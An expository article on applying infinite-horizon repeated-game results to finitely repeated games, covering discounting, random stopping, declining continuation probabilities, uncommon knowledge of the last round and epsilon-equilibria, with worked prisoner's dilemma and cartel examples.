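# Discounting methods for applying infinite-horizon repeated-game results to finitely repeated interactions

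## Repeated games, discounting and the last round

In game theory, a repeated game models a lasting relationship. The same players face the same decision in every round, and before each choice they see everything that happened earlier. Economists use the model for cartels and for treaties between states because it explains why people may cooperate today for fear of what others will do to them tomorrow, which a model of a single encounter cannot. Many of the central results, however, concern games that never end, in which each round counts a little less than the one before, while real relationships do end. A result proved for endless play may hold almost unchanged in a long finite game or fail at every finite length, and it is often hard to tell beforehand which.

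The stage game is the single-round game that the players repeat. The main example here is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Each cell gives Row's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting gives a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does (3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, 0 instead of −1 if the other defects). Two players who meet only once therefore both defect and get 0, although both would have got 2 by cooperating.

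Repeating a game gives each player many more strategies. A history is the full record of moves so far, and a strategy is a rule that specifies a move after every possible history, including histories the strategy itself rules out. Over three rounds of this small game, a strategy must specify a move for each of 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 histories. With two moves available each time, each player has 2^21, or about two million, strategies that involve no randomizing.

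A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. It can depend on threats that players would not want to carry out when the time came. Subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy after any history of play, including one in which someone has already deviated from their strategy.

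### What the discount factor stands for

The discount factor δ is a number between 0 and 1 by which each further round's payoff is multiplied. A player who receives x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on values the stream at

x₁ + δx₂ + δ²x₃ + …

A payoff of x in every round has a discounted sum of x/(1 − δ), which grows without limit as δ approaches 1. To keep the numbers on the scale of a single round, theorists multiply the sum by 1 − δ and call the result the average discounted payoff. Steady cooperation then has an average of 2 at every δ. A single payoff of 3 followed by zeros has an average of 3(1 − δ), or 0.3 when δ is 0.9.

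In its oldest interpretation, the discount factor δ represents impatience, meaning that a player would rather have a dollar now than next year. It can also be a continuation probability, the chance that another round follows the present one, in which case later payoffs count for less because they may never arrive. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, combines the two. If players discount time at a rate ρ and the game stops after each round with probability ω, then δ = (1 − ω)/(1 + ρ). With a 5% rate of time preference and a 10% chance of stopping, δ is about 0.86.

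Discounting also has a purely mathematical reading, which does not require players to be impatient or unsure about the future. Sorin (1992), in *Repeated Games with Complete Information*, takes the behaviour of long games as the main aim of the theory. One can study this behaviour by averaging the payoffs of T rounds equally and letting T grow, or by giving round t the weight (1 − δ)δ^(t−1) and letting δ approach 1. In both cases the weights add up to 1 and are spread more thinly over more rounds. At δ = 0.99, the first round has a weight of 1%, as it would in an equally weighted game of 100 rounds.

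In the infinitely repeated game, all three readings of δ lead to the same formula and so to the same equilibria, but their implications differ when play is finite. An impatient player in a fifty-round game still has to consider the last round. With a constant chance of stopping, the game is certain to end at some point, but the expected number of rounds ahead never shrinks, so there is no fixed last round to consider. Rasmusen warns that imposing a last period on such a game, however far beyond its expected length, would change it radically. Someone who uses δ only to approach a limit still has to show that the limit resembles the long finite games it is meant to represent.

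### Cooperation when no round is the last

The trigger strategy is to cooperate until someone defects and to defect in every later round. Suppose both players of the prisoner's dilemma use it in the endless game. Staying with it yields 2 in every round, a discounted sum of 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 3 at once. From then on the opponent defects for ever, the best reply is to defect as well, and every later payoff is 0. Cooperation therefore holds if

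2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, that is, δ ≥ 1/3.

The comparison is the same in round 1 and in round 1,000, because the remaining game is always the same. The threat is also credible, because once both players are defecting forever, a player who switches back to cooperation gets −1 instead of 0 and doesn't change later play. So the pair of trigger strategies is subgame perfect whenever δ is at least 1/3.

When δ is below 1/3, no other punishment can sustain steady cooperation, because a player who always defects never gets less than 0 and the trigger strategy already holds a defector to that. Equilibria can appear suddenly as δ rises. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a prisoner's dilemma with other payoffs in which permanent defection is the only equilibrium for δ below 1/2, while many more equilibria, including steady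 cooperation, appear at 1/2.

The threshold does not depend on the lone cooperator's payoff of −1. As Rasmusen notes for his own version of the game, a player considering defecting alone can never end up as the lone cooperator. Rasmusen's payoffs of 7 for mutual cooperation, 8 for a lone defector and 0 for mutual defection give a threshold of only 1/8, because the gain from defecting is small compared with what the defector loses.

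Tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move, shows why subgame perfection matters. In the running example, two tit-for-tat players also cooperate throughout, and neither gains by deviating if δ is at least 1/3. If Row defects once, however, the strategy requires Column to retaliate, then Row to retaliate in turn, and so on, which gives Column 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on. When δ is above 1/3, Column would do better to ignore the defection and collect 2 in every round. Column would therefore rather not carry out the threat that deterred Row from defecting. The pair is subgame perfect only when δ is exactly 1/3, where every comparison is a tie.

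Cooperation is one of very many outcomes that patient players can sustain. The general result is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew a version of it before anyone published it. Its discounted form is due to Fudenberg and Maskin. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest level to which the others can hold him when he replies as well as he can. Take any average payoffs that the players could reach by some mixture of moves and that give each of them more than this minimum. With two players, there is then a threshold below 1 such that for every δ above it some subgame perfect equilibrium has exactly those average discounted payoffs. (To hit them exactly, the players may need a public random signal on which to coordinate their moves.)

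With three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin also require the set of such payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players, so that the group can reward individuals for having carried out a punishment. They show what can go wrong without this condition in a three-player game where everyone always receives the same payoff, so punishing another player means punishing oneself. The minmax payoff is 0, but no subgame perfect equilibrium gives less than 1/4, however patient the players are.

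In the running prisoner's dilemma example, the minmax payoff is also 0, and the payoffs covered by the theorem fill a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (8/3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 8/3). Some of these payoffs are very unequal. If the players alternate between mutual cooperation and rounds in which Row defects while Column cooperates, Row averages about 2.5 and Column about 0.5 when δ is near 1. Column accepts this because refusing brings 0. The threat of permanent defection sustains the alternation once δ reaches about 0.77, compared with 1/3 for steady cooperation, so the patience required depends on which outcome the players are trying to sustain.

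Rasmusen proves that, under similar conditions and with δ close enough to 1, any moves over any finite number of rounds can belong to a subgame perfect equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. An observer who watches finitely many rounds therefore cannot show that the players are out of equilibrium. Finding an equilibrium that fits the observed behaviour means little unless there is a further reason to expect that equilibrium.

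### The same game with a known last round

If both players know that round T is the last, backward induction solves the game from its end. No round follows round T, so both players face the one-shot dilemma and defect, whatever has happened before. In round T − 1, they know that no move they make can alter round T, and defecting still yields 1 more than cooperating, so they defect again. The same reasoning applies to round T − 2, and so on back to round 1.

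Making the finite game longer or the players more patient does not sustain cooperation. In a game of 1,000 undiscounted rounds, steady cooperation would give each player 2,000, but the only subgame perfect equilibrium gives each of them 0.

The flaw in the trigger strategy is small. Against an opponent who uses it, a player with δ above 1/3 does best to cooperate through round T − 1 and defect only in round T, which gains a single unit. But an opponent who foresees this has no reason to cooperate in round T − 1, which removes the reason to cooperate in round T − 2, and so on back to the first round.

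Cooperation is also impossible in Nash equilibria that are not subgame perfect. Suppose a player cooperates with positive probability in some Nash equilibrium, and consider the last round in which this happens. Both players defect in every later round, with payoffs of 0. The cooperating player could instead defect in that round, gain 1, and keep defecting, which guarantees at least 0 in each later round. This deviation is profitable, so the strategies cannot be an equilibrium. Sorin proves more generally that if the minmax payoffs are the only equilibrium payoffs of the stage game, they are also the only average Nash equilibrium payoffs at every finite length. The corresponding result for subgame perfect equilibrium, which Rasmusen credits to Michel Moreaux, requires only that the stage game have a single equilibrium.

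The argument requires each player to know T, to know that the other knows it, and to trust the other to reason correctly in every remaining round. It also depends on these particular definitions of equilibrium. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) uses a different one, in which a player follows the trigger strategy with the same probability at every history, and its condition for full cooperation holds in the running example when there are at least two rounds.

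### Close payoffs, distant equilibria

One might expect a very long game to be nearly the same as an endless one, and as far as payoffs go it is. In the average discounted payoff, the rounds after T have a combined weight of

(1 − δ)(δ^T + δ^(T+1) + …) = δ^T.

At δ = 0.9, the rounds after the fiftieth account for about 0.5% of the total discount weight. No payoff in the running example exceeds 3 in absolute value, so for any pair of strategies, ending the infinite game after round 50 changes each player's discounted average payoff by less than 0.02. Yet in equilibrium both players can get as much as 2 each in the infinite game, but at most 0 each in the fifty-round game.

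Payoffs after round T have a total weight of δ^T when viewed from round 1, which can be negligible. But an equilibrium has to hold at each decision, and a player who has reached round T weighs those payoffs far more heavily. In round 50 of the infinitely repeated game, a player puts a weight of 1 − δ on the present round and δ on all later rounds. At δ = 0.9, later rounds carry 90% of the weight, and they are the player's only reason to cooperate. That reason is absent in round 50 of the fifty-round game because no later rounds remain.

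The tail's share of the total weight also depends on how patient the players are. It goes to zero as T grows with δ fixed, but it approaches 100% as δ approaches 1 with T fixed, and the folk theorem applies when δ is near 1. At δ = 0.99, the rounds after the fiftieth still have about 60% of the weight, and it takes 459 rounds to bring the tail below 1%, compared with 44 rounds at δ = 0.9.

Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, report that some call this gap between the two kinds of game the "finite horizon paradox". They doubt that the number of rounds explains it, and give the example of an endless prisoner's dilemma in which the discount factor declines over time towards 1/2. Mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone cooperator gets −3. If a lone defector gets 5, the trigger condition requires a discount factor of at least 0.6 for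 cooperation. The factor eventually drops below that for good, which makes cooperation impossible from then on, and the earlier rounds unravel as they would before a known last round. The only equilibrium payoff is therefore 0 each, as in a finite game, however slowly the factor falls. If a lone defector gets 4, the requirement is 0.5, which the factor never quite reaches, so a slow enough decline allows every payoff in the folk theorem. Benoît and Krishna conclude that one should look for a threat that is credible near the end of play and large enough to discipline the players.

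Others would use the infinite-horizon model even for games with a known end. Benoît and Krishna attribute to the economist Ariel Rubinstein the view that players generally perceive a repeated game as endless, even when they know it is short. Benoît and Krishna find it odd that otherwise rational people would see twenty rounds as infinitely many. They also object that the model gives no particular reason to expect the change in behaviour that observers typically see near the end. The second objection is stronger, because even though people may well ignore a distant last round, a model without a last round cannot predict when they will begin to take it into account.

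Theorists have proposed many ways to extend results about infinitely repeated games to finite ones. Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026) list several in *Refundable Deposits*, including uncertainty about when the game will stop, limits on the complexity of strategies, outside enforcement, and ε-equilibrium, a weaker notion of equilibrium in which players pass up small gains. They object that each of these changes the information, the horizon or the rules, or relaxes the standard of rationality. They are right, though some of the changes describe real relationships better than the original assumptions did. This raises the question of which infinite-horizon results still hold when the game is finite, and what one must add to the game, or take away from the players, to preserve them.

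## A prisoner's dilemma that may stop after any round

Suppose that a random draw after each round of the prisoner's dilemma decides whether the players continue, and that the probability of continuing is δ however long they have played. The game ends after finitely many rounds, but the players cannot foresee which round will be the last. It has the same equilibria as the infinitely repeated game with discount factor δ, because every pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs in both games.

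The proof takes a few lines. Fix the players' strategies, and let xₜ be one player's payoff in round t if the game gets that far. Round 1 takes place for certain, round 2 with probability δ, and round t with probability δ^(t−1), since the game has to survive t − 1 draws. The player's expected total is therefore

x₁ + δx₂ + δ²x₃ + …

which is the discounted sum in the endless game. (If the players randomize, xₜ stands for the expected payoff in round t, given that they reach it.) The same holds from any later point. Once the players are in round t, the chance of at least k more rounds is δ^k, whatever has happened so far. Someone who considers defecting in round 7 compares the same two numbers in both games, so the subgame perfect equilibria coincide as well.

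The endless discounted game and the game with random stopping match only in their expected payoffs. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, call the two games strategically equivalent but not realisation-equivalent, meaning that the same strategies can lead to different distributions of payoffs. At δ = 0.9, steady cooperation in the endless game has a discounted sum of 20. With random stopping, the total payoff averages 20, but it is only 2 in one game out of ten and more than 40 in about one out of eight.

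The proof assumes that players care only about their expected total payoff. A player who needs 3 units and has no use for more will defect at any δ below 1, because defecting against a cooperator in round 1 secures all 3 at once, while cooperating yields 2 and leaves the rest dependent on a second round. The formula also fails for players who maximize their average payoff per round played. They give extra weight to round 1, which may be the only one, and in the running example they can sustain steady cooperation only if δ is at least about 0.53, compared with 1/3 for players who maximize the total.

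The stopping chance must also be the same in every round, as Benoît and Krishna note, and it must not depend on the players' moves, since they would then be choosing the discount factor too. There must be no maximum number of rounds. Both players must know the stopping chance and know that the other knows it. If Column believes that another round follows with probability 0.2, the expected number of later rounds is 0.25, and they can bring Column at most 0.75 in total, less than the immediate gain of 1 from defecting. Column then defects in round 1, and a Row who foresees this does too, even if Row puts the chance of another round at 0.9.

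As in Rasmusen's formula, impatience and the chance of stopping combine into one factor. If a player values a payoff one round later at a fraction β of its present value, and the game continues after each round with probability q, the player gives the payoff of round t a weight of (βq)^(t−1). In the running example, cooperation requires that βq be at least 1/3. When q is 0.4, very patient players can cooperate, but players with β = 0.8 cannot, because 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, which is just below 1/3. Independent continuation probabilities also multiply. If each of two partners stays for another round with probability 0.95, and the game ends when either leaves, the continuation probability is 0.95², or about 0.90.

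### Ten rounds on average and exactly ten

With δ = 0.9, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. One game in ten stops after the first round, slightly more than half are over by the end of round 7, and about 35% go beyond round 10. Fewer than 4% last exactly ten rounds. Two players who always cooperate can expect 20 each, the same as in a game of exactly ten rounds. The expected number of rounds remaining is also the same in both games at the start, but differs as play continues.

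| Present round | Further rounds, if the game lasts exactly ten | Expected further rounds, if δ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 |

Defecting in round 10 gains 1 in either game. It puts nothing at risk in the fixed game, but with random stopping it forfeits nine expected rounds of cooperation, worth 18. The trigger strategy therefore works with random stopping, while cooperation in the fixed game unravels completely. Dal Bó (2002) found in *Cooperation under the shadow of the future* that people cooperate less when the length is fixed than under random stopping with the same expected length.

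If δ stays at 0.9 but play cannot go beyond round 50, both players defect in every round, even though only about 0.6% of games would get as far as round 50 and the limit shortens the expected length only from 10 rounds to 9.95. Both would defect in round 50 because no round can follow it. In round 49 there is still a 90% chance of another round, but that gives them no reason to cooperate, because they will defect in it anyway. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Each player therefore gets 0, compared with the expected 20 that each can get in an equilibrium of the game without the limit.

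A known upper limit on the number of rounds rules out cooperation in theory, even if the length below it is highly uncertain. *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments* (Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which the game lasted between 7 and 17 rounds, and all participants knew these bounds. Lengths of 11, 12 and 13 rounds had a probability of 4% each, and the other eight lengths had 11% each. The chance of another round was therefore at least 2/3 after each of the first fifteen rounds. With the payoffs in the experiment, a constant chance of about 0.54 would be enough for steady cooperation. The theory nevertheless predicts defection throughout, because both players would defect in round 17.

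Taken strictly, this rules out a constant continuation probability for any relationship between two people, since everyone knows that neither will be alive in two hundred years. However, Bruttel and colleagues show how much the players must know for cooperation to unravel. In the last possible round, it is enough that both players are selfish, because defecting is better whatever the other does. In the round before, each must also know that the other is selfish. One round earlier, each must know that the other knows this, and each further step back adds another layer. A limit of 17 rounds requires 16 layers of knowledge. For two people who meet daily, a limit of two hundred years requires about 73,000. It is hard to believe that anyone's behaviour today depends on the 73,000th layer, so the constant-probability model seems the better description when the limit is remote and vague, even though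 the limit is real. The case for using that model is much weaker when the limit is 17 rounds.

### A falling chance of another round

A fixed limit on the number of rounds is an extreme case of a declining continuation probability, which stays at 0.9 until the last round and then drops to zero. In many relationships the decline is gradual, as partners age or a market shrinks. Whether cooperation can last then depends on how low the probability eventually falls, compared with the temptation to defect.

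In Benoît and Krishna's endless game with a discount factor that declines towards 1/2, players can cooperate if a lone defector gets 4 but not if a lone defector gets 5. To see how the early rounds depend on the late ones, let δₜ be the probability that round t takes place once round t − 1 has, with

δₜ = 1/2 + γ^t/2,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The closer γ is to 1, the more slowly the probability falls. The other payoffs are 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection and −3 for a lone cooperator. From the standpoint of round t, all later rounds together have a weight of

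Aₜ = δₜ₊₁ + δₜ₊₁δₜ₊₂ + …

This weight falls towards 1 but stays above it. The trigger strategy works as long as the loss of later cooperation, 2Aₜ, is at least as large as the immediate gain from defecting.

If a lone defector gets 4, the gain is 2, and 2Aₜ always exceeds it, though by an ever smaller margin. If a lone defector gets 5, the gain is 3, and the condition Aₜ ≥ 1.5 eventually fails. If γ is 0.99, the probabilities are below 0.6 from round 161 on, so Aₜ is below 1.5 in those rounds.

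Once Aₜ stays below 1.5, no strategy sustains cooperation, even one more elaborate than the trigger strategy. When a lone defector gets 5, a player always gains 3 by defecting (5 instead of 2, or 0 instead of −3), and so cooperates only if later play is worth at least 3. For both to cooperate in the same round, later play must be worth at least 6 to the pair. But no round gives the pair more than 4, so later play is worth at most 4Aₜ, which is less than 6. Mutual cooperation therefore never occurs in these late rounds. Without it, a round gives the pair at most 5 − 3 = 2, so later play is worth at most 2Aₜ, which is less than 3. Since neither player can be forced below 0, neither can get as much as 3, and so neither cooperates alone. (This argument assumes that players do not randomize their moves, but Benoît and Krishna's result holds in general.) Since both players defect in all late rounds,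 by backward induction they defect in the earlier ones too.

With γ at 0.99, the players reach round 161 less than once in 10²⁰ games, but the payoffs there still determine whether they can cooperate in round 1. Raising γ to 0.999 moves the critical date to round 1,609 and changes nothing else.

Arribas and Urbano (2000), in *Repeated Games with Probabilistic Horizon*, start from the probability that the game ends after each round. For stage games with finitely many moves, they find that cooperation depends on the limit of the ratio between two successive ending probabilities. With a constant continuation probability δ, this ratio is always δ. If the ratio tends to zero, cooperation is impossible. This happens when the game's length follows a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counts of random events. With a mean of 100 rounds, the ratio falls below 1/3 around round 300, which the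 game practically never reaches, and keeps falling, so the players in the running example defect from the start. A game with the same mean length but a constant continuation probability of 0.99 easily allows cooperation. The expected length is therefore a poor guide to whether an infinite-horizon result applies.

A probability that drops and then recovers does much less harm to cooperation. Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, describes a folk theorem by Baye and Jansen for games in which the discount factor varies at random and the players observe its present value before they move. They can cooperate when it is high and defect without penalty when it is low. Suppose the chance of another round in the running example is 0.95 in nine rounds out of ten and 0.05 in the remaining one, drawn independently each round. Under this rule, the future is worth about 12.9 to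 a player at the start of any round, before the draw. In a good round, a player who defects gains 1 but loses 0.95 × 12.9, or about 12. In a bad round, a player has only about 0.6 to lose, so nobody can be expected to cooperate. Players can still cooperate in good rounds because more good rounds are likely to follow.

#### Probabilities that fall to zero

If the continuation probability declines to zero, players cannot sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with two moves. Defecting always gains at least a fixed amount, and eventually the future is worth less than that. The same argument applies to every stage game with finitely many moves and a single equilibrium, because at any other combination of moves, some player can gain at least a fixed amount by deviating.

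When players can choose from a continuous range of actions, there need not be a smallest gain from shirking. Suppose each player chooses a level of effort a, which gives the other player a and costs the player a²/2. In a single round neither makes any effort, although an effort of 1 by both would give each of them 1/2. If both halve their efforts, the benefit each receives from the other falls by half, but the saving from shirking falls to a quarter. Lowering effort therefore reduces the gain from shirking faster than it reduces the loss from ending cooperation, so the players can keep cooperating at lower levels of effort as further rounds become less likely.

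How small the scale becomes depends on how fast the probabilities fall. Let aₜ be the effort that both players make in round t, with a return to no effort for ever if anyone shirks, and let Vₜ be the value of all play from round t on. Shirking saves aₜ²/2 and forfeits δₜ₊₁Vₜ₊₁. The largest effort the players can sustain makes these equal, and then

Vₜ = aₜ − aₜ²/2 + δₜ₊₁Vₜ₊₁ = aₜ.

Since Vₜ₊₁ equals aₜ₊₁ for the same reason, aₜ² = 2δₜ₊₁aₜ₊₁. Taking logarithms and substituting again and again gives

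ln aₜ = ln 2 + (1/2) ln δₜ₊₁ + (1/4) ln δₜ₊₂ + (1/8) ln δₜ₊₃ + …

This applies once the probabilities are below 1/2, so that the sustainable effort stays below the efficient level of 1. The players can sustain some effort in every round if the sum on the right is finite, but none if it is minus infinity.

Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, show that for a class of stage games with smooth payoffs and an inefficient equilibrium, an equilibrium other than endless repetition of the one-shot equilibrium exists if and only if the sum of (ln δₜ)/2^t is finite. This condition is surprisingly easy to meet. If a second round follows the first with probability 0.1, a third follows the second with probability 0.01, and so on, with the probability falling tenfold each time, the players in the effort game can still sustain efforts of 0.02, 0.002, 0.0002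 and so on. But if each probability is the square of the one before (0.1, 0.01, 0.0001, 0.00000001), all the terms in the sum are equal, so the sum diverges and cooperation disappears.

Efforts this small matter mainly because they can support larger ones in earlier rounds. Suppose a long stretch with a constant discount factor comes first. The prospect of losing a little cooperation at the end can support a small effort in each of many earlier rounds. A player who shirks would lose the benefit of all those efforts, and the threat of that loss can support much larger ones. Benoît and Krishna show that the slow-decline condition therefore yields the full folk theorem for the combined game, as the constant factor approaches 1 and the first stretch grows long. Arribas and Urbano likewise find that in games with differentiable payoffs, distributions whose ratio of ending probabilities tends to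 zero rule out cooperation only in some cases. So whether an infinite-horizon result still holds when the weight on the future tends to zero can depend on whether a model's players choose between two moves or set a level, which modellers often decide for convenience.

### A last round that is not common knowledge

All the unravelling so far starts from a limit, or a decline, that is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Players can know a lot about the length of a game without that knowledge being common knowledge.

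*Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) reports an experiment that uses a simple method to keep the game's end from being common knowledge. One player hears the true number of rounds, R, the other hears R − 5, and neither knows whether their number is the true one. A player who hears 20 can conclude that the game lasts 20 or 25 rounds. But if it lasts 25, the other player has heard 25 and thinks that 30 rounds are possible, which would mean that someone has heard 30 and allows for 35. Each player knows a round by which the game must be over, but no such round is common knowledge. Both permanent defection and cooperation until the second-last round are then outcomes of subgame perfect equilibria.

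Backward induction can fail even when the uncertainty is much smaller than five rounds and each player is almost certain when the game will end. In *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the players always know the length T to within one round, and with probability 1 − ε they know it exactly. Nash equilibria can still approximate any outcome that the folk theorem allows, in the prisoner's dilemma or any other one-shot game. The final version, Abraham Neyman's *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999), allows the players to know T only to within K rounds either way and gives two further senses in which the departure from common knowledge is small. Large deviations of T from its expected value are exponentially unlikely, and when the players know T exactly, this knowledge is mutual to about εT layers. If T is around 1,000 and ε is 1%, there are about ten layers of each player knowing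 that the other knows, too few for backward induction, which needs 999 to unravel cooperation from round 1,000 to round 1.

In Salmi's own model, two partners each know when they will leave, but not when the other will, and the game ends with the first departure. The two dates are drawn independently, with each partner having a probability δ of staying for one more round. If neither partner knew either date in advance, this would be an ordinary game with random stopping and a continuation probability of δ². Cooperation would then require δ² ≥ 1/3 with the payoffs of the running example.

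Suppose Row knows that round 20 will be Row's last. Row will defect in that round but may still cooperate in round 19. Cooperating in round 19 lowers Row's payoff in that round by 1, but Column will then cooperate in round 20 unless Column's own last round is 20 or earlier. Row would get 3 from defecting against a cooperating Column. If Column is still present in round 19, the chance that Column stays beyond round 20 is δ², so Row does at least as well by cooperating in round 19 if 3δ² ≥ 1. This threshold is the same as when neither player knows their last round. Row has more to lose by defecting in earlier rounds, so the condition is sufficient there too. If the players told each other their last rounds, both would defect in every round.

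The result depends on Row's belief that Column will probably not leave at the same time. Salmi therefore considers partners whose leaving dates coincide with probability α and are otherwise independent. With the running payoffs, the simple trigger strategy can work only if α is below 1/2. At higher values, Row believes in the second-last round that Column is too likely to be about to defect as well. In another equilibrium, both partners cooperate with certainty until their dates are fairly close, then begin to randomize. Each round in which Column continues to cooperate is evidence that Column's date is later. For every α below 1, the average payoffs in this equilibrium approach those of full cooperation as δ approaches 1.

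We can calculate how much cooperation the players lose in one of Salmi's variants, where the game has a single end date and each player independently learns it in advance with probability α. A player who does not know the date cooperates until someone defects. An informed Row is willing to give up 1 now by cooperating if there is at least a 1/3 chance that Column will cooperate both in this round and in the next, when Row can collect 3. In equilibrium an informed Column randomizes so as to keep that chance at exactly 1/3. The probability that Column is still cooperating therefore falls to a third every two rounds, until only an uninformed Column would still cooperate. With α = 0.99, it has to fall from 100% to 1%, which takes eight rounds of randomizing before the last round. With α = 0.999 it takes twelve. Each time 1 − α is divided by three, the players lose just two more rounds of certain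 cooperation, whether the game lasts a hundred rounds or a million. If α is exactly 1, nothing stops cooperation from unravelling.

This result is much more favorable to cooperation than the ban on rounds beyond the fiftieth, but the equilibrium is fragile in one respect. The players must randomize with precise probabilities, yet they are indifferent between their moves and so have no positive reason to choose those probabilities. Permanent defection also remains an equilibrium throughout. Salmi expects the result to fail if the partners' dates become more and more synchronized over time, because players would then have to start randomizing earlier and earlier. The mechanism depends on a lasting chance that the other player will still be willing to cooperate after one's own last round.

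Private knowledge of the length matters even in games where the players cannot gain by cooperating. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and the value is the amount that the first player can guarantee and the second can prevent the first from exceeding. If each player also has private information about the payoffs, an endless game may have no value, because the most the first player can guarantee may be less than the lowest limit the second can enforce. Neyman (2012), in *The Value of Two-Person Zero-Sum Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, proves that every number between these two amounts is the value of a long finite game in which the players have suitably different information about the uncertain length.

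### Games inside simulations

Kovarik and colleagues apply the equivalence between random stopping and discounting to AI agents that meet only once but can watch a simulation of their meeting before they act. The simulated agents may first watch a simulation too, and so on. At each level, the agents are shown a further simulation with probability p and otherwise must act at once. The deepest simulation corresponds to round 1 of a repeated game and the real meeting to the last round, which is the only one that counts for payoffs. The chance that the real meeting corresponds to round t is (1 − p)p^(t−1). This is also the weight of round t in the average discounted payoff of an endless game with discount factor p, so the two games are strategically equivalent. In the running example, the agents can sustain cooperation by cooperating unless an earlier simulation shows a defection, provided p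 is at least 1/3. The agents must be unable to tell whether they are in a simulation, since one that knew it was real would defect. A fixed limit on the number of nested simulations has the same effect as the ban on play beyond round 50, because agents that have watched the maximum number know that their meeting is real.

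## A prisoner's dilemma and a bargaining game of known length

When the last round is known, the trigger strategy fails to be an equilibrium only because a player can gain one unit by defecting in that round. In 1980 the economist Roy Radner kept the known last round but assumed that players accept any strategy whose payoff is within a small amount ε of the best they could get. A set of strategies is an ε-equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy, and a perfect ε-equilibrium if the same holds after every history.

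### Players who pass up small gains

Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, apply the idea to a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of the running example. They number the periods from 0 to N, so the game has N + 1 rounds. Against a trigger strategy, a patient player's best deviation is to defect in period N only. This gains 1 when the time comes, but from the standpoint of period 0 the gain is worth just δ^N. Two trigger strategies are therefore an ε-equilibrium once

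δ^N < ε.

With δ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the condition first holds at N = 90, where 0.95^90 is about 0.0099. The discounted payoffs from steady cooperation over those 91 rounds add up to about 39.6, so each player passes up about 0.025% of the total.

The strictness of a given ε depends on the payoff scale, which here is the discounted sum. If the players apply the same tolerance of 0.01 to the average discounted payoff, which is the sum multiplied by 0.05, N = 32 is enough.

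Radner studied a cartel in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (reprinted 2009). Firms choose their outputs in each of finitely many rounds, and total output determines the price. If the industry lasts long compared with the number of firms, there are ε-equilibria in which the cartel survives for any given number of rounds. If there are many firms compared with the number of rounds, every ε-equilibrium is close to perfect competition.

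A simple example shows why the number of firms matters. Suppose that n firms produce at no cost and that the price is 1 minus the average output per firm, so that the market grows with the number of firms. In a cartel, each firm produces 1/2 and earns 1/4 per round. A firm that cheats can expand its output a lot before the price falls much, and the most it can gain in one round is (n − 1)²/(16n). This is about 0.5 with ten firms and 6.1 with a hundred. Radner measures payoffs as undiscounted averages, so a firm that cheats only in the last of T rounds raises its payoff by this gain divided by T. With a tolerance of 0.01, the cartel can last to the end if there are at least 51 rounds with ten firms, or 613 with a hundred.

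### Measuring the gain when the last round arrives

Mailath and colleagues object that a gain can look small merely because it is far away. In period 90 of the dilemma, defecting yields 3 instead of 2, and no later round remains in which the player could lose anything. The player then gains a whole unit, though discounting to the start of the game reduces it to 0.0099. A player who would not give up a whole unit at the start has no evident reason to do so at the end.

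They therefore distinguish two versions of perfect ε-equilibrium. In the ex ante version, which matches the calculation above, players consider deviations after every history but discount the gains back to the start of the game. In the contemporaneous version, they value each gain as of the period in which they would deviate. The two versions coincide without discounting, but the contemporaneous one is much stricter when players discount. For any ε below 1, defecting in the last round gains a player more than ε, whatever has happened before, so cooperation unravels back to period 0 and constant defection is the only equilibrium, even in a game of a million rounds.

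Strictly, this holds only for players who do not randomize. A player who cooperates in the last round with probability ε loses only ε. When ε is large, the chance of cooperation in the last round can reward a player for cooperating with certainty one round earlier. With δ = 0.95, this requires an ε of at least about 0.345. Randomizing hardly matters when ε is small. If ε is 0.01, all the cooperation it makes possible is worth at most about 0.03 to either player, however long the game.

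The contemporaneous version can be interpreted in terms of uncertainty about the payoffs. Mailath and colleagues prove that a pure strategy profile meets the contemporaneous condition if and only if it is a subgame perfect equilibrium of some game whose payoffs differ from the original ones by at most ε/2. For example, raising the last-round payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 2.5 and lowering the lone defector's from 3 to 2.5 makes the trigger strategies an exact equilibrium of the finite dilemma. A modeller who thinks the last-round payoffs may be wrong by half a unit therefore cannot rule out cooperation, but one who trusts them to within a tenth of a unit can, regardless of the game's length.

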